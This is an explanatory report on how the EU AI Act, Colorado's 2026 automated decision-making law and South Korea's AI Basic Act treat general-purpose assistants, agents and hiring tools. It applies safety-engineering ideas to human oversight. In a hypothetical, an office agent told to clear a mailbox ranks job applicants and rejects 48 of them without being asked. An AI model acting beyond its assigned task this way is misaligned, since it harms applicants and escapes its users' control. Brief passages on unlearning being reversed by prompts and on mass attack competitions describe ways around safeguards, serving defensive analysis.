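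The supplier is also better placed to reduce the harm. It can test the assistant on thousands of CVs and retrain it, or make it refuse to rank people, while the employer can only change the prompt. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) allocates duties along the value chain according to principles that include control, foreseeability and benefit. All three support making the supplier responsible for the assistant's design. The employer controls how recruiters use the assistant's answers, which is a reason to give the employer duties as well, but not to release the supplier.

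The case for a narrower reading also relies on the text. Article 3(12) refers to a "specific context", and a product meant for every task has no specific context. Article 25(1)(c) mentions general-purpose systems by name, so legislators evidently expected many of them to enter the market outside the high-risk class and to become high-risk only when someone gave them a sensitive use. If broad marketing were enough to make an assistant high-risk, that provision would apply to far fewer systems.

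Paragraph 12 also gives weight to whether a high-risk use is "reasonably foreseeable", a phrase Article 3(13) uses for misuse. A foreseeable use that the provider does not intend should stay outside the intended purpose. The Commission avoids contradicting itself outright by requiring broad presentation and treating foreseeability only as a supporting factor, but a court might still find that it has merged intended purpose with foreseeable misuse.

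The practical objection is that a supplier that wanted to keep an unrestricted assistant on the market would need suitable test data and thresholds for each of the uses listed in Annex III. There are about 25, including marking exams, examining asylum applications and prioritising emergency calls. At a hypothetical €100,000 per use, testing would cost €2.5 million, which a leading AI company could easily afford and a small one could not. Even enough money may not solve the problem, because the accuracy of a ranking depends on the job, the applicants and the wording of the prompt, so a good result for one employer is weak evidence of accuracy for the next. A ladder's stated use keeps the list of tests manageable, but a statement that covers every use of an assistant cannot.

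Most suppliers would therefore probably choose to exclude the listed uses. DLA Piper expects this to be demanding, because many suppliers already advertise their products for human resources, recruitment, legal research or public-sector decisions. A supplier would have to remove such examples from everything it publishes, but paragraph 12 does not expressly require it to change the software. If two companies sold the same assistant, only one of them could be selling a high-risk system, solely because their brochures differed. The company whose brochure excluded the listed uses would also avoid the duty to help under Article 25(2), even if thousands of recruiters kept pasting CVs into its assistant.

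Paragraph 12 is most convincing where a supplier promotes a high-risk use and disclaims it in the small print. It is less convincing where the supplier advertises a general product and never mentions hiring, although a promise of help with "every task" supports the Commission's view. Its main weakness is that a supplier may be able to avoid high-risk classification just by wording its materials consistently. The final guidelines could fix this by asking whether the supplier has taken reasonable technical steps to support its exclusion, such as making the assistant decline requests to rank applicants. Unlike a change of wording, such steps would reduce the harm, though they would never be complete, since a recruiter can ask for a "comparison table" instead.

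### Agents that choose their own steps

An AI agent plans and carries out a task with little human involvement, using tools such as a mailbox, a calendar or a web browser. The Act has no separate category for agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent's legal position depends on the field it works in, the external actions it takes and the people whose rights those actions affect. An agent that screens CVs, ranks candidates and drafts rejection emails is high-risk, while one with the same architecture that summarises meeting notes is subject only to transparency duties.

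This works well enough when a company sells a recruitment agent. The European Commission extends its rule on split modules to an agent's linked actions, so the provider cannot avoid the high-risk class by arguing that each step is harmless on its own. Booking an interview, for example, is no longer harmless when the same agent has chosen whom to invite.

The definition works less well when an agent ends up in a high-risk use that nobody chose. Suppose a manager tells an office agent to clear a backlog of 400 emails, and 60 of them are job applications. The agent invites the 12 strongest applicants to call the office and politely rejects the other 48. It has ranked job applicants, although the supplier did not offer it as a hiring tool and the manager did not ask for a ranking.

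If the supplier advertised the agent for any office task, paragraph 12 would make it the provider of a high-risk system. If the supplier consistently excluded hiring, only the employer could be the provider, but Article 25(1)(c) requires someone to have modified the intended purpose, and the manager did not do so in any ordinary sense. There may then be no provider of a high-risk system, even though 48 people have lost their chance of a job. CERRE considers Article 25(1)(c) poorly suited to such cases and calls for guidance on how to divide responsibility between the agent's provider and the organisation in which it operates. The employer could be held responsible because it gave the agent access to the mailbox, but nearly every organisation that uses an office agent does the same.

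Nannini and colleagues describe a similar dilemma for companies that sell platforms on which customers build their own agents. Such a company cannot predict every use. It can restrict the platform's purpose through both contract terms and technical controls, for example by excluding employment, credit and healthcare, or it can design for the most demanding class it can reasonably foresee. If it does neither, it may become subject to duties because of a customer's high-risk use.

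Although the provider of a general agent cannot list everything people will do with it, it can list what the agent is able to do. For Nannini and colleagues, the provider's basic task is to draw up a complete inventory of what the agent can do in the outside world, which data it moves, which systems it connects to and whom it affects. For the office agent, the provider could use such an inventory to set limits like these:

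- **Permissions.** The agent may read and label emails but not send or delete them.
- **Data.** It has no access to the recruitment mailbox or the applicant database.
- **Approval.** A person must approve any message that refuses someone a job, a refund or a service.
- **Handover.** When the agent finds a job application, it stops and passes it to a recruiter.

Nannini and colleagues want providers to restrict an agent's privileges outside the generative model. The model may misinterpret or fail to follow limits that exist only as instructions. A conventional program that controls access to an agent's mailbox, for example, can block a forbidden command whatever the model produces.

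They also propose grouping an agent's actions in four levels, from the field of work through the business process and the type of decision to the single action. Each action takes on the risk level of the groups above it. An email confirming a lunch order would need no approval, while one rejecting an applicant would count as a hiring decision and need a person's approval first. This lets the provider attach safeguards to types of decision without foreseeing every task.

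These limits are easier to test than a general statement of purpose, but they do not replace it. An agent that can read and send email can reject a job applicant, so the software still has to recognise what an email is about. A filter that detects 98% of job applications would miss about one of the sixty in the manager's backlog. Withholding permission to send would prevent these rejections, but the agent could not then clear the backlog. The provider's inventory also does not capture later changes to the agent. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

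## Regulating the decision or the model instead of the system

The AI Act attaches most of its duties to a system with a stated purpose, so an office agent that ends up rejecting job applicants can fall outside them. Lawmakers could instead attach duties to a decision about a person, such as refusing someone a job, or to a model with certain capabilities, whatever companies later build on it.

A system with a purpose exists before anyone uses it, so the provider can test it in advance and an authority can inspect it. But how the provider words that purpose affects the system's risk class, and the law has trouble with uses that nobody planned.

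A law that regulates decisions can apply regardless of the software used, because each decision has a date, an affected person and an organisation that made it. However, many of the law's duties start only after the person has been turned down, and an employer often knows little about how its software works.

A fault that would spread to every product built on a model is best corrected in the model itself, because only the developer can retrain it. But the developer doesn't know who will use the model or for what. The developer can test whether the model helps people write malware, but not whether it ranks warehouse applicants fairly for an unknown employer.

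### Colorado's first law

Colorado has tried regulating both AI systems and decisions. According to Boudjalis in *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act*, the state's 2024 act covered "high-risk" AI systems that make or substantially influence decisions in areas such as employment, housing, lending and healthcare. The definition already depended on the decision, but the main duties concerned the system. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful unequal treatment that results from an AI system. Deployers, except most with fewer than 50 employees, also had to run risk management programmes and assess each system's impact.

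Governor Jared Polis signed the act on 17 May 2024 but complained that it created a "complex compliance regime", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Legislators postponed its start from 1 February to 30 June 2026. In April 2026, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the act in federal court. The state's attorney general agreed to delay enforcement, and the court ordered a pause.

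Legislators introduced a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 1 May. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the official bill page, records votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. Polis signed the bill on 14 May. The 2024 act never took effect, so nobody can say from experience how much discrimination its duties would have prevented or what they would have cost.

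The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but enforcement may start later. The court's order also covers any replacement passed in the same session, and it protects companies from investigation over anything they do up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that the pause was still in place in early October.

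### What the 2026 law drops and keeps

Legislators removed the duty of reasonable care, the risk programmes and the impact assessments, as Morrison Foerster (2026), another law firm, sets out. They also dropped the notices that companies would have had to send to the attorney general. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* keeps or adds these duties:

- Developers must tell deployers what the technology is for, what kinds of data they trained it on, what limitations they know of, and how to monitor and review its output.
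- Deployers must tell people in advance that they use the technology in such decisions. A prominent public notice is enough.
- After an adverse outcome, such as a rejection, the deployer has 30 days to describe the decision and the technology's role in it.
- The person can then have factual errors in their data corrected and ask for a human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable".
- Developers and deployers must keep records for at least three years.

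The law applies to "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences a consequential decision, meaning one about education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, healthcare, or essential government services and benefits. An output materially influences a decision if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. The law excludes spell-checking by name, whereas determining its status under the AI Act takes several steps. Tools that people use solely to summarise or organise information for human review are also excluded.

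The office agent that turned away 48 job applicants would probably be covered, because its output determined who was invited to call, even though the supplier never offered it as a hiring tool. The law exempts technology that gives consumers information or generates content for them, if nobody intends it for consequential decisions and its usage policy forbids that use. This exemption fits a public chatbot better than an agent clearing a mailbox, although a supplier could argue otherwise. If the agent is covered, the employer has already broken the law, since it should have given notice before using the agent but gave none because it didn't know the agent was making hiring decisions.

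### When a ranking influences a decision

Because the law's coverage depends on how much an output influences a decision, an employer's duties depend on how its recruiters used the ranking. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), published in August, offered two possible tests. Under the stricter one, an output is exempt only if its effect on the decision is "trifling, trivial, or incidental". Under the looser one, it is exempt if it isn't a substantial factor, which may be the case when other information played a significantly larger role. The department's October draft adopts the looser test.

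Both versions presume that the output influenced the decision if it is about the person, the decision-maker saw it or used it to screen what they saw, and it matches the outcome. These conditions fit most résumé-ranking software, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, a commentary by an employment law firm. An employer can rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that someone with authority and relevant knowledge independently reviewed substantial other information.

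The presumption is hardest to rebut where the tool had the most influence. Suppose an employer receives 4,000 applications and its recruiter reads only the fifty that the tool ranks highest. The employer may be able to show that the recruiter judged those fifty CVs on their merits, but it can't show this for the other 3,950, because nobody read them.

Business groups object to the third condition. Crenshaw (2026) of the US Chamber of Commerce argues in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the condition confuses correlation with causation. If a recruiter sees the scores but independently assesses all 4,000 applicants, and agrees with the tool 90% of the time, the presumption could apply to 3,600 decisions that the tool did not affect. The logic is sound, but the presumption only determines who must produce evidence. The employer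 knows what its recruiter read and can record it, while the applicant has no way of finding out.

The technology industry association CCIA (2026) complains that Colorado's threshold is much lower than California's, where the technology must replace or substantially replace human decision-making. The difference may be small for the ranking tool, because California requires a human reviewer to analyse the output and other relevant information (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*), and no reviewer does that for the 3,950 unread applicants. But California's rules apply only to businesses above certain sizes, while Colorado's would also apply to a café that ranks twenty applicants for a summer job.

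### What applicants learn from an explanation

Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both Colorado laws, said that people refused a job or housing by automated technology "deserve to know what criteria went into that decision" and that he hopes they will be able to correct mistakes. The Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* quotes both remarks.

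The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require the employer to give the woman the tool ranked nine-hundredth her score and the specific reasons for her rejection, including any inference drawn from her employment history. A reference to "internal standards" would not be enough. If the software had misread a date and wrongly recorded a gap in her employment, she could have the error corrected. But her gap is real, and the law doesn't require anyone to correct a score or prediction, so her best option is to ask for a human review.

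The cost of such reviews rises with the number of people the employer turns away:

review time = rejected applicants × share who ask for a review × time per review

If the employer fills 30 posts, rejects 3,970 people, and 5% of those rejected ask for a 20-minute review, the reviews take about 66 hours. Reading all 4,000 CVs for three minutes each would have taken 200 hours, so the tool still saves time. The café with twenty applicants might have one review to do. The work required by decision-based duties grows with the number of people affected, whereas the AI Act's classification does not depend on that number.

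The employer could try to refuse, since the law requires review only where it is commercially reasonable. The August draft would make the employer prove that review is not reasonable, given the harm, the employer's size and the cost. It presumes that review is reasonable only when someone suffers a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, such as housing. Losing one interview would probably not meet that standard.

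A more serious weakness is that discrimination is a pattern across many decisions, and each applicant sees only one. If an employer denies interviews to 200 applicants because of career gaps and 180 of them are women, each receives a letter that truthfully cites the gap, but no letter shows the imbalance. An impact assessment under the 2024 act could have revealed it before any of the 200 applied, if the deployer had done the assessment properly.

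Existing discrimination law still applies, and the 2026 law adds rules on how courts divide fault between developers and deployers. It also voids contracts in which one of them shifts liability for its own discrimination to the other. These provisions give a developer some reason to test for bias. The disclosure duty may discourage testing, because developers have to report only "known" limitations and risks, and one that never tests its tool has fewer to report. The Colorado Department of Law asked in its August notice whether developers should have to disclose that they had done no testing.

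Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, so applicants cannot sue under it. Until 2030, a company generally gets 60 days to correct a violation, if correction is possible, before facing enforcement action. Consumer groups want stricter rules. EPIC, a privacy organisation, testified in October that many of the draft provisions would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility for harm.

The case for repeal was strongest for deployers that bought their software and were too large for the exemption, because they would have had to run a risk programme for a product they hadn't built and often couldn't inspect. It was weaker for developers, because they can test a ranking tool once for all their customers. Legislators could have kept a testing duty for developers alone, but they removed the duty of care for both.

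### EU duties on general-purpose models

Model-based duties apply earlier than either kind of Colorado law, before a product or an employer is involved. Since 2 August 2025 the AI Act has required every provider of a general-purpose AI model to keep technical documentation, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. The provider must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. Models released under a free and open-source licence are largely exempt from the documentation duties, unless they pose systemic risk.

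The Act defines systemic risk as risk that comes from the most capable models and can spread at scale across the EU. Recital 110 lists dangers including help with chemical and biological weapons, offensive cyber capabilities and loss of human control. Providers of such models must test them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering.

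Article 51 presumes that a model belongs to this class if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train it. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication. For the usual kind of language model, developers estimate the total with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a token is a word or part of a word. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. With twice as many parameters, it would take about 1.8 × 10^25 operations and exceed the threshold.

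A provider whose model exceeds the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, taking into account its capabilities and number of users.

None of this would directly protect the woman with the career gap. If the software company built its ranking tool on a general-purpose model, it would receive documentation about the model but would still have to test the rankings itself. The model's provider has no duty to check how one customer's tool treats people who have cared for a parent.

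### Training compute as a measure of capability

Regulators use training compute because developers can calculate it before training begins, and it doesn't depend on how they describe the product. More compute has also generally produced more capable models. Measuring capability directly would be better in principle, but that is possible only once there is a model to test.

However, the relationship between compute and capability changes quickly. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, December 2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of these models advanced the frontier of AI capability, so a law with a threshold of 10^26 would have missed some of the most capable models in the world. They may still exceed the EU's lower threshold, but equally capable models could fall below it in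 the future. If the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability fell by two-thirds each year, a level that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 4 × 10^24 in three years, well below the EU's threshold.

A fixed threshold also covers more and more models that are no longer at the frontier. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Lowering the threshold would catch more of the efficient models, but also many weaker ones whose providers would have to test for dangers their models probably don't pose.

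Outsiders also have difficulty checking how much compute is behind a model. Anthropic says public estimates for its models have typically been too high. An authority that relied on those estimates would have pursued the wrong models, so in practice authorities depend on what developers report.

Training compute also excludes the computing power that people use on a model afterwards. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that agents can solve harder tasks when evaluators let them use more compute during a test. The same trained model can therefore be more or less capable depending on how much compute its user gives it. This would also be a problem if capability tests replaced compute thresholds, because a test that allows too little compute can make a dangerous model look safe.

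Compute is still useful for deciding which models to examine first. The EU's rules suit this use because the Commission can add an efficient model that falls below the threshold or exempt a harmless one above it. Given Anthropic's figures, a threshold that alone determined a model's class would be much harder to defend.

### South Korea's two classes

South Korea regulates both uses and models. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 (Eichen, *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*). The Act's "high-impact" class covers listed uses that can seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights, including hiring and loan screening. Its "high-performance" class covers systems trained with at least 10^26 operations, according to *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), an overview by the law firm Cooley.

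Operators of high-impact AI must give a meaningful explanation of its results and the main criteria behind them, and a summary of the training data. They must also have a plan to protect users, a way for people to intervene, and records of their safety measures. They must make efforts to assess the effect on fundamental rights beforehand, which is weaker than a duty to carry out the assessment. A separate article requires safety measures for high-performance AI. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* points out that one system can belong to both classes and have to meet both sets of rules. A hiring tool built on a very large model would belong to both, but one built on an equally capable, more efficient model might have to meet only the high-impact rules.

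The penalties are light. Digital Watch's *South Korea sets the global standard for frontier AI regulation* gives a maximum fine of 30 million won, roughly US$20,000, and says authorities will issue corrective orders first. According to the US International Trade Administration, the ministry in charge is also generally deferring fines and investigations for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm such as deaths or human-rights violations.

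IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite* criticises this grace period and quotes the ministry's aim of an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". That description of the law goes somewhat too far, because the duties have applied since January and customers can already ask suppliers whether they comply. But a large company has little financial reason to hurry, and a year without routine investigations will produce little evidence of whether the rules work.

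### The ranking tool under three laws

The table assumes that a software company sells the tool for recruitment and that an employer uses it to choose whom to interview.

| | EU | Colorado | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the law applies | The tool's intended purpose is recruitment | The ranking materially influences who gets the job | Hiring is a high-impact use |
| Main duties before a decision | Risk management, checks for bias, documentation, conformity assessment | Documents for the employer, notice to applicants | User protection plan, human oversight, safety records |
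| What a rejected applicant can obtain | An explanation of the tool's role in the decision | Reasons within 30 days, correction of factual errors, human review where commercially reasonable | An explanation of the result and the main criteria |
| Start date | 2 December 2027 | 1 January 2027, with enforcement subject to the court's order | 22 January 2026, with most fines deferred |

If the recruiter stopped using the ranking and read every CV, Colorado's duties would no longer apply to those decisions. The software company's duties under the AI Act would stay the same, because it would still be selling a tool for recruitment. If the employer instead replaced the tool with a general assistant and asked it for the ten best candidates, Colorado's law would still apply to the employer. Whether the AI Act's duties applied would depend on what the assistant's supplier had published about its purpose.

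## The hierarchy of risk controls and human oversight

The EU, Colorado and South Korea all rely partly on people to catch an AI system's mistakes. Safety engineers would consider this one of the weaker kinds of protection. Under their hierarchy of controls, they design out a hazard if possible, guard against whatever remains, and use warnings only for what design and guards cannot handle. Article 9(5) of the AI Act adopts this approach, and Article 14 requires human oversight for every high-risk system.

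### Design, guards and information

Machine designers know the hierarchy as the three-step method. It appears in ISO 12100, the main international standard on machine safety, and in ISO/IEC Guide 51. Ziosi and colleagues explain that it assumes a protective feature that is part of the product itself will probably keep working, whereas a guard can fail or a worker can get round it, and people don't always follow instructions.

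On a press that stamps brackets out of sheet metal, a worker slides a sheet between two tools, and the upper tool drops, crushing any hand in between. The designer could narrow the opening to a few millimetres, so that the sheet fits but a finger doesn't. If the sheets are too thick for that, the designer can add a gate with a switch that stops the press from moving while the gate is open. The last option is information, such as a warning sign and an hour of training.

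Some invented numbers show why the order matters. Suppose the worker loads 100,000 sheets a year and, despite the sign, reaches in at the wrong moment once in 50,000 loads. With only the sign, the press crushes two hands a year. A gate whose switch fails once in 10,000 times cuts this to 0.0002 a year, and the narrow opening cuts it to zero. Now suppose longer shifts tire the worker, who reaches in at the wrong moment three times as often and, on one shift in ten, tapes down the switch to save time. The press with the sign now causes six injuries a year and the press with the gate about 0.6. The press with the narrow opening still causes none, because its safety doesn't depend on how anyone behaves.

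Workplace safety specialists use a version with five levels. In a factory that cleans parts with a toxic solvent, they would be:

1. Elimination: keep the parts clean, so that nobody has to wash them.
2. Substitution: use a water-based detergent instead.
3. Engineering controls: put an extractor hood over the tank.
4. Administrative controls: train the workers and limit their hours at the tank.
5. Personal protective equipment: give them respirators.

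Administrative controls and protective equipment come last because they work only if people cooperate every day. This version of the hierarchy also separates giving up a dangerous activity from doing it more safely, a distinction that matters for AI.

### How Article 9(5) uses the three steps

Under Article 9(5), a provider must eliminate or reduce risks through design and development "as far as technically feasible". Where appropriate, it must add control measures for risks it cannot eliminate. It must also give deployers the information Article 13 requires and, where appropriate, training. The risk that remains after these steps, called the residual risk, must be acceptable.

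Article 9(5) closely follows the wording of the EU's Medical Devices Regulation but omits the explicit ranking of the steps. The regulation requires manufacturers to take them "in the following order of priority", and EU machinery law has a similar phrase. Article 9(5) only requires providers to ensure all three. The order is still implied, since the control measures are for risks that design cannot eliminate. But a provider that skipped a difficult design change and wrote a longer manual instead could defend that choice more easily than a press manufacturer could.

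The table applies the steps to the press, to the applicant-ranking tool and to a chatbot built on a language model. The chatbot interviews applicants by text and summarises their answers for a recruiter. One hazard is that it might ask a woman whether she plans to have children.

| Step | Press | Ranking tool | Interview chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and development | Narrow opening | Learn from job-related test results instead of past hiring decisions | Leave discriminatory interviews out of the training data; train the model not to ask about family |
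| Control measures | Gate with a switch | Hold back any shortlist on which women are unexpectedly rare | Filter out questions about pregnancy or children |
| Information and training | Sign and training | Tell employers that the tool marks down career gaps | Tell employers that such questions may still get through, and in which languages |

The design step is harder for the ranking tool than it appears in the table. If the provider deletes the field "months out of work", the tool can still infer the gap from the job dates. If the provider also deletes the dates, the tool can no longer tell two years' experience from twenty. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) notes in its review of earlier research that hiring tools can disadvantage a protected group even when they never receive the protected characteristic.

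Removing information can also make the tool less accurate. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, built models to predict which applicants would do well at a simple arithmetic task. They first tried a software toolkit for reducing bias, but they couldn't get satisfactory results for gender and nationality at the same time. So they removed both characteristics from the input, and accuracy fell from 91.3% to 84.5%. (They had no separate test data, so both figures may be too high.)

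Removing an input is "technically feasible", and Article 9(5) mentions no exception for lost accuracy, but Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy. The conflict is easy to resolve in this case, because the extra accuracy came from judging people by their gender and nationality, which an employer has no right to do. It would be harder for employment dates, which employers have good reasons to want.

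### Whether training can remove a hazard

Nobody can point to one part of a language model that produces improper questions, in the way an engineer can point to the part of an industrial press that crushes hands. The model has learned how people talk from a huge amount of text, and whether a question is harmful depends on the setting as well as the words. "Do you have children?" is a friendly question at a party but may be evidence of discrimination in a job interview.

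This makes it hard to remove the hazard by choosing the training data. Ziosi and colleagues compare data filtering to inherently safe design because it acts before the model has learned anything. They also note that it is expensive, that filters make mistakes, that quality can suffer, and that whether a text is harmful often depends on its context. Early evidence suggests that filtering can keep models from learning some complex scientific and engineering subjects, but is much less effective against simpler tendencies such as toxic language. A habit of asking women about children seems more like a tendency than a body of knowledge, so filtering probably wouldn't remove it.

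Developers can also train the model further, for instance by rewarding it for asking only about the applicant's skills. Suppose that before this training the chatbot asks about family in 1 of every 100 interviews, and afterwards in 1 of every 10,000. Across 500,000 interviews a year, the number of improper questions falls from 5,000 to 50. The hazard is much smaller but still there, and a test of 10,000 interviews would have about a 37% chance of missing it.

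The new rate may not hold everywhere. Ziosi and colleagues report that language models tend to be less safe in languages with little training data, so a chatbot that behaves well in German could behave worse in Maltese. They also describe "unlearning", a family of methods for removing a capability from a trained model. These methods suppress the capability in most situations, but people can often restore it with clever prompts or a little retraining. In one public competition, participants carried out more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from leading companies. Applicants have little reason to attack an interview chatbot to make it ask about children, so the language problem matters more here.

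Article 9(5) accepts either elimination or reduction of risk at the design stage, so training legally counts as a design measure. But engineers put design first because its effects last, and the effects of training may not. A conventional filter that blocks every question containing "children" or "pregnant" is crude and would miss "Is it just you at home?", but it applies the same rule whatever the model produces, as does the program that blocks an office agent's forbidden commands. For some hazards, a control measure outside the model may therefore be more dependable than training, which reverses the usual order of design before control measures.

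The closest equivalent to the narrow opening is removing a function. The provider could have people write a fixed list of forty questions and let the software only choose among them. The software could then never ask about children, in any language, whatever the applicant wrote. The employer would lose follow-up questions, which may be why it wanted a language model. The provider would presumably argue that a chatbot without follow-up questions is a different product, and that the duty to reduce risk under Article 9(5) doesn't require it to build one. People who work on machinery safety have the same argument about presses that need a wide opening, and they usually settle it by asking whether the job really requires one.

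Testing a finished model can't replace safety decisions made during development. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises developers of advanced AI for arguing that a system is safe because they found nothing wrong with it at release. In aerospace, they write, an engine is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development, and firing birds into it is just one of many steps in the safety argument.

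### Hazards that no single component contains

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has argued for decades that many accidents happen without any part breaking. One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which was lost in 1999. As its legs unfolded, they probably jolted the sensors that detected touchdown. The software registered the jolt as a landing and shut off the engines while the craft was still above the ground. The sensors and the software each worked as specified, but nobody had allowed for how they would interact.

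Leveson's accident model, STAMP, treats safety as a problem of control. It looks at who or what controls each process, what information they receive, and what they can do when something goes wrong. Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, has applied this system-safety approach to AI. He argues that engineers must consider the users, organisations and institutions around a model as well as the model itself. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, consider STAMP particularly relevant to AI agents.

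In the ranking example, the provider's tool accurately predicts past hiring decisions. The recruiter has time to read fifty CVs and sensibly starts at the top. The manager checks whether the new hires do well, and they do. Each has done a reasonable job, but the woman ranked nine-hundredth still has no chance. Nobody finds out, because nobody gets any information about the people the tool ranked low.

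A system-safety engineer would add a way for the provider to learn about strong candidates the tool wrongly rejected. For example, each recruiter could read fifty CVs picked at random from the tool's lower ranks and report any strong candidates to the provider. If the tool wrongly denies 1 in 200 applicants an interview, one recruiter would find 0.25 of them on average, too few to show a pattern. A hundred recruiters would find about 25 in total, and if nearly all of those were women with career gaps, the provider would notice.

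System-safety engineers also prefer eliminating a hazard to warning about it, but they look for hazards in the whole system, including how people use the model. A provider that looks only inside its model could complete every step of Article 9(5) without considering that recruiters stop reading after fifty CVs, although the article tells providers to take account of deployers' expected knowledge and the context of use.

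### Several imperfect barriers

When no single measure is reliable enough, engineers use several. Nuclear engineers call this defence in depth. In a typical reactor, radioactive material would have to escape from the fuel pellet, its metal cladding, the cooling circuit and the containment building before it reached anyone outside.

Suppose the interview chatbot has three barriers against improper questions: its training, a filter, and a second model that reviews each message. Each misses 10% of the questions it should stop. If the misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is:

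0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

If all three barriers miss the same questions, the combined miss rate is 10%, and the second and third barriers add nothing. The overlap is usually only partial, but even a small one raises the miss rate considerably. Suppose none of the barriers can recognise 1% of improper questions because of how they are phrased, and the misses are independent for the rest. The combined miss rate is then about 1.1%, eleven times the 0.1% expected under full independence. If the unrecognisable share is 5%, the combined rate is about 5%, and a fourth barrier of the same kind would hardly change it.

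When one event disables several safeguards at once, engineers call it a common-cause failure. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, one tsunami knocked out nearly all the emergency generators, which were supposed to back each other up. In AI, the common cause may be shared training data. If a company trains a chatbot, its filter and a reviewing model on the same English-language examples, all three may fail in Maltese. A provider that claims the benefit of three barriers should therefore measure how often they fail together. Multiplying their separate failure rates may underestimate the joint failure rate by a factor of fifty.

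Providers can make barriers more independent by using ones that work differently. A word filter and a language model, for example, are likely to miss different things. A person seems to differ even more from either, which is part of the appeal of human oversight.

### Oversight under Article 14

Article 14 requires the provider to make oversight effective by building in the necessary features where feasible or specifying measures for the deployer to take. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the competence, training and authority to do this.

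Human oversight depends on a person deciding to act, for example by pressing a stop button that the provider has built. In the hierarchy, it is therefore closer to a warning sign on a press than to an opening too narrow for a hand. EU machinery law likewise requires emergency stops to back up other safeguards, not replace them. Article 14 of the AI Act is less direct about this, although it refers in particular to risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements.

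Srivastava and Sah place oversight in a formula for expected loss:

expected loss = chance of a failure × chance that the failure leads to harm × average severity of the harm

Better design lowers the first factor, and oversight lowers the second. The paper argues that companies spend too much on design and too little on oversight. Its main example is the trading firm Knight Capital, whose faulty software lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012. The paper estimates that the expected loss would have been about $74 million with better oversight and $45 million with better testing. The inputs to both estimates are assumptions, so they don't settle which is the better investment.

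The formula also leaves something out. It assumes that harm occurs only when the system fails, but an overseer can turn a correct output into a wrong decision. A fuller version counts both kinds of error:

share of wrong decisions = *e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *w*

Here *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the overseer corrects, and *w* the share of correct outputs that the overseer wrongly changes. Suppose the system is wrong 5% of the time, and the overseer corrects half of those errors but wrongly changes 4% of the correct outputs. Then 6.3% of decisions are wrong, compared with 5% without an overseer. The overseer would reduce the error rate only if it wrongly changed fewer than about 2.6% of the correct outputs.

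### Experiments with biased recommendations

Gaudeul and colleagues, most of them at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested human oversight on 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. The applicants were members of the public who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to repay. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. Professionals earned more when the applicants they chose had performed better.

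The researchers split the professionals into three groups. One group of 460 decided alone. A second group of 474 saw grades from a "fair" system, which ignored gender and nationality. The third group of 477 saw grades from a "generic" system, which used both and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair system than the discriminatory one. When they decided alone, they favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair system. With the generic system, they favoured men and discriminated against Italians. The fair system did not reduce bias by nationality.

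The researchers had told the professionals that relying on the generic system might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how much each applicant's gender and nationality counted. The professionals therefore had the kind of information that Articles 13 and 14 are supposed to provide, but the system's bias still affected their choices. Most did have a financial reason to follow its advice, since they would have earned more by always doing so. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, so real recruiters may face a similar temptation.

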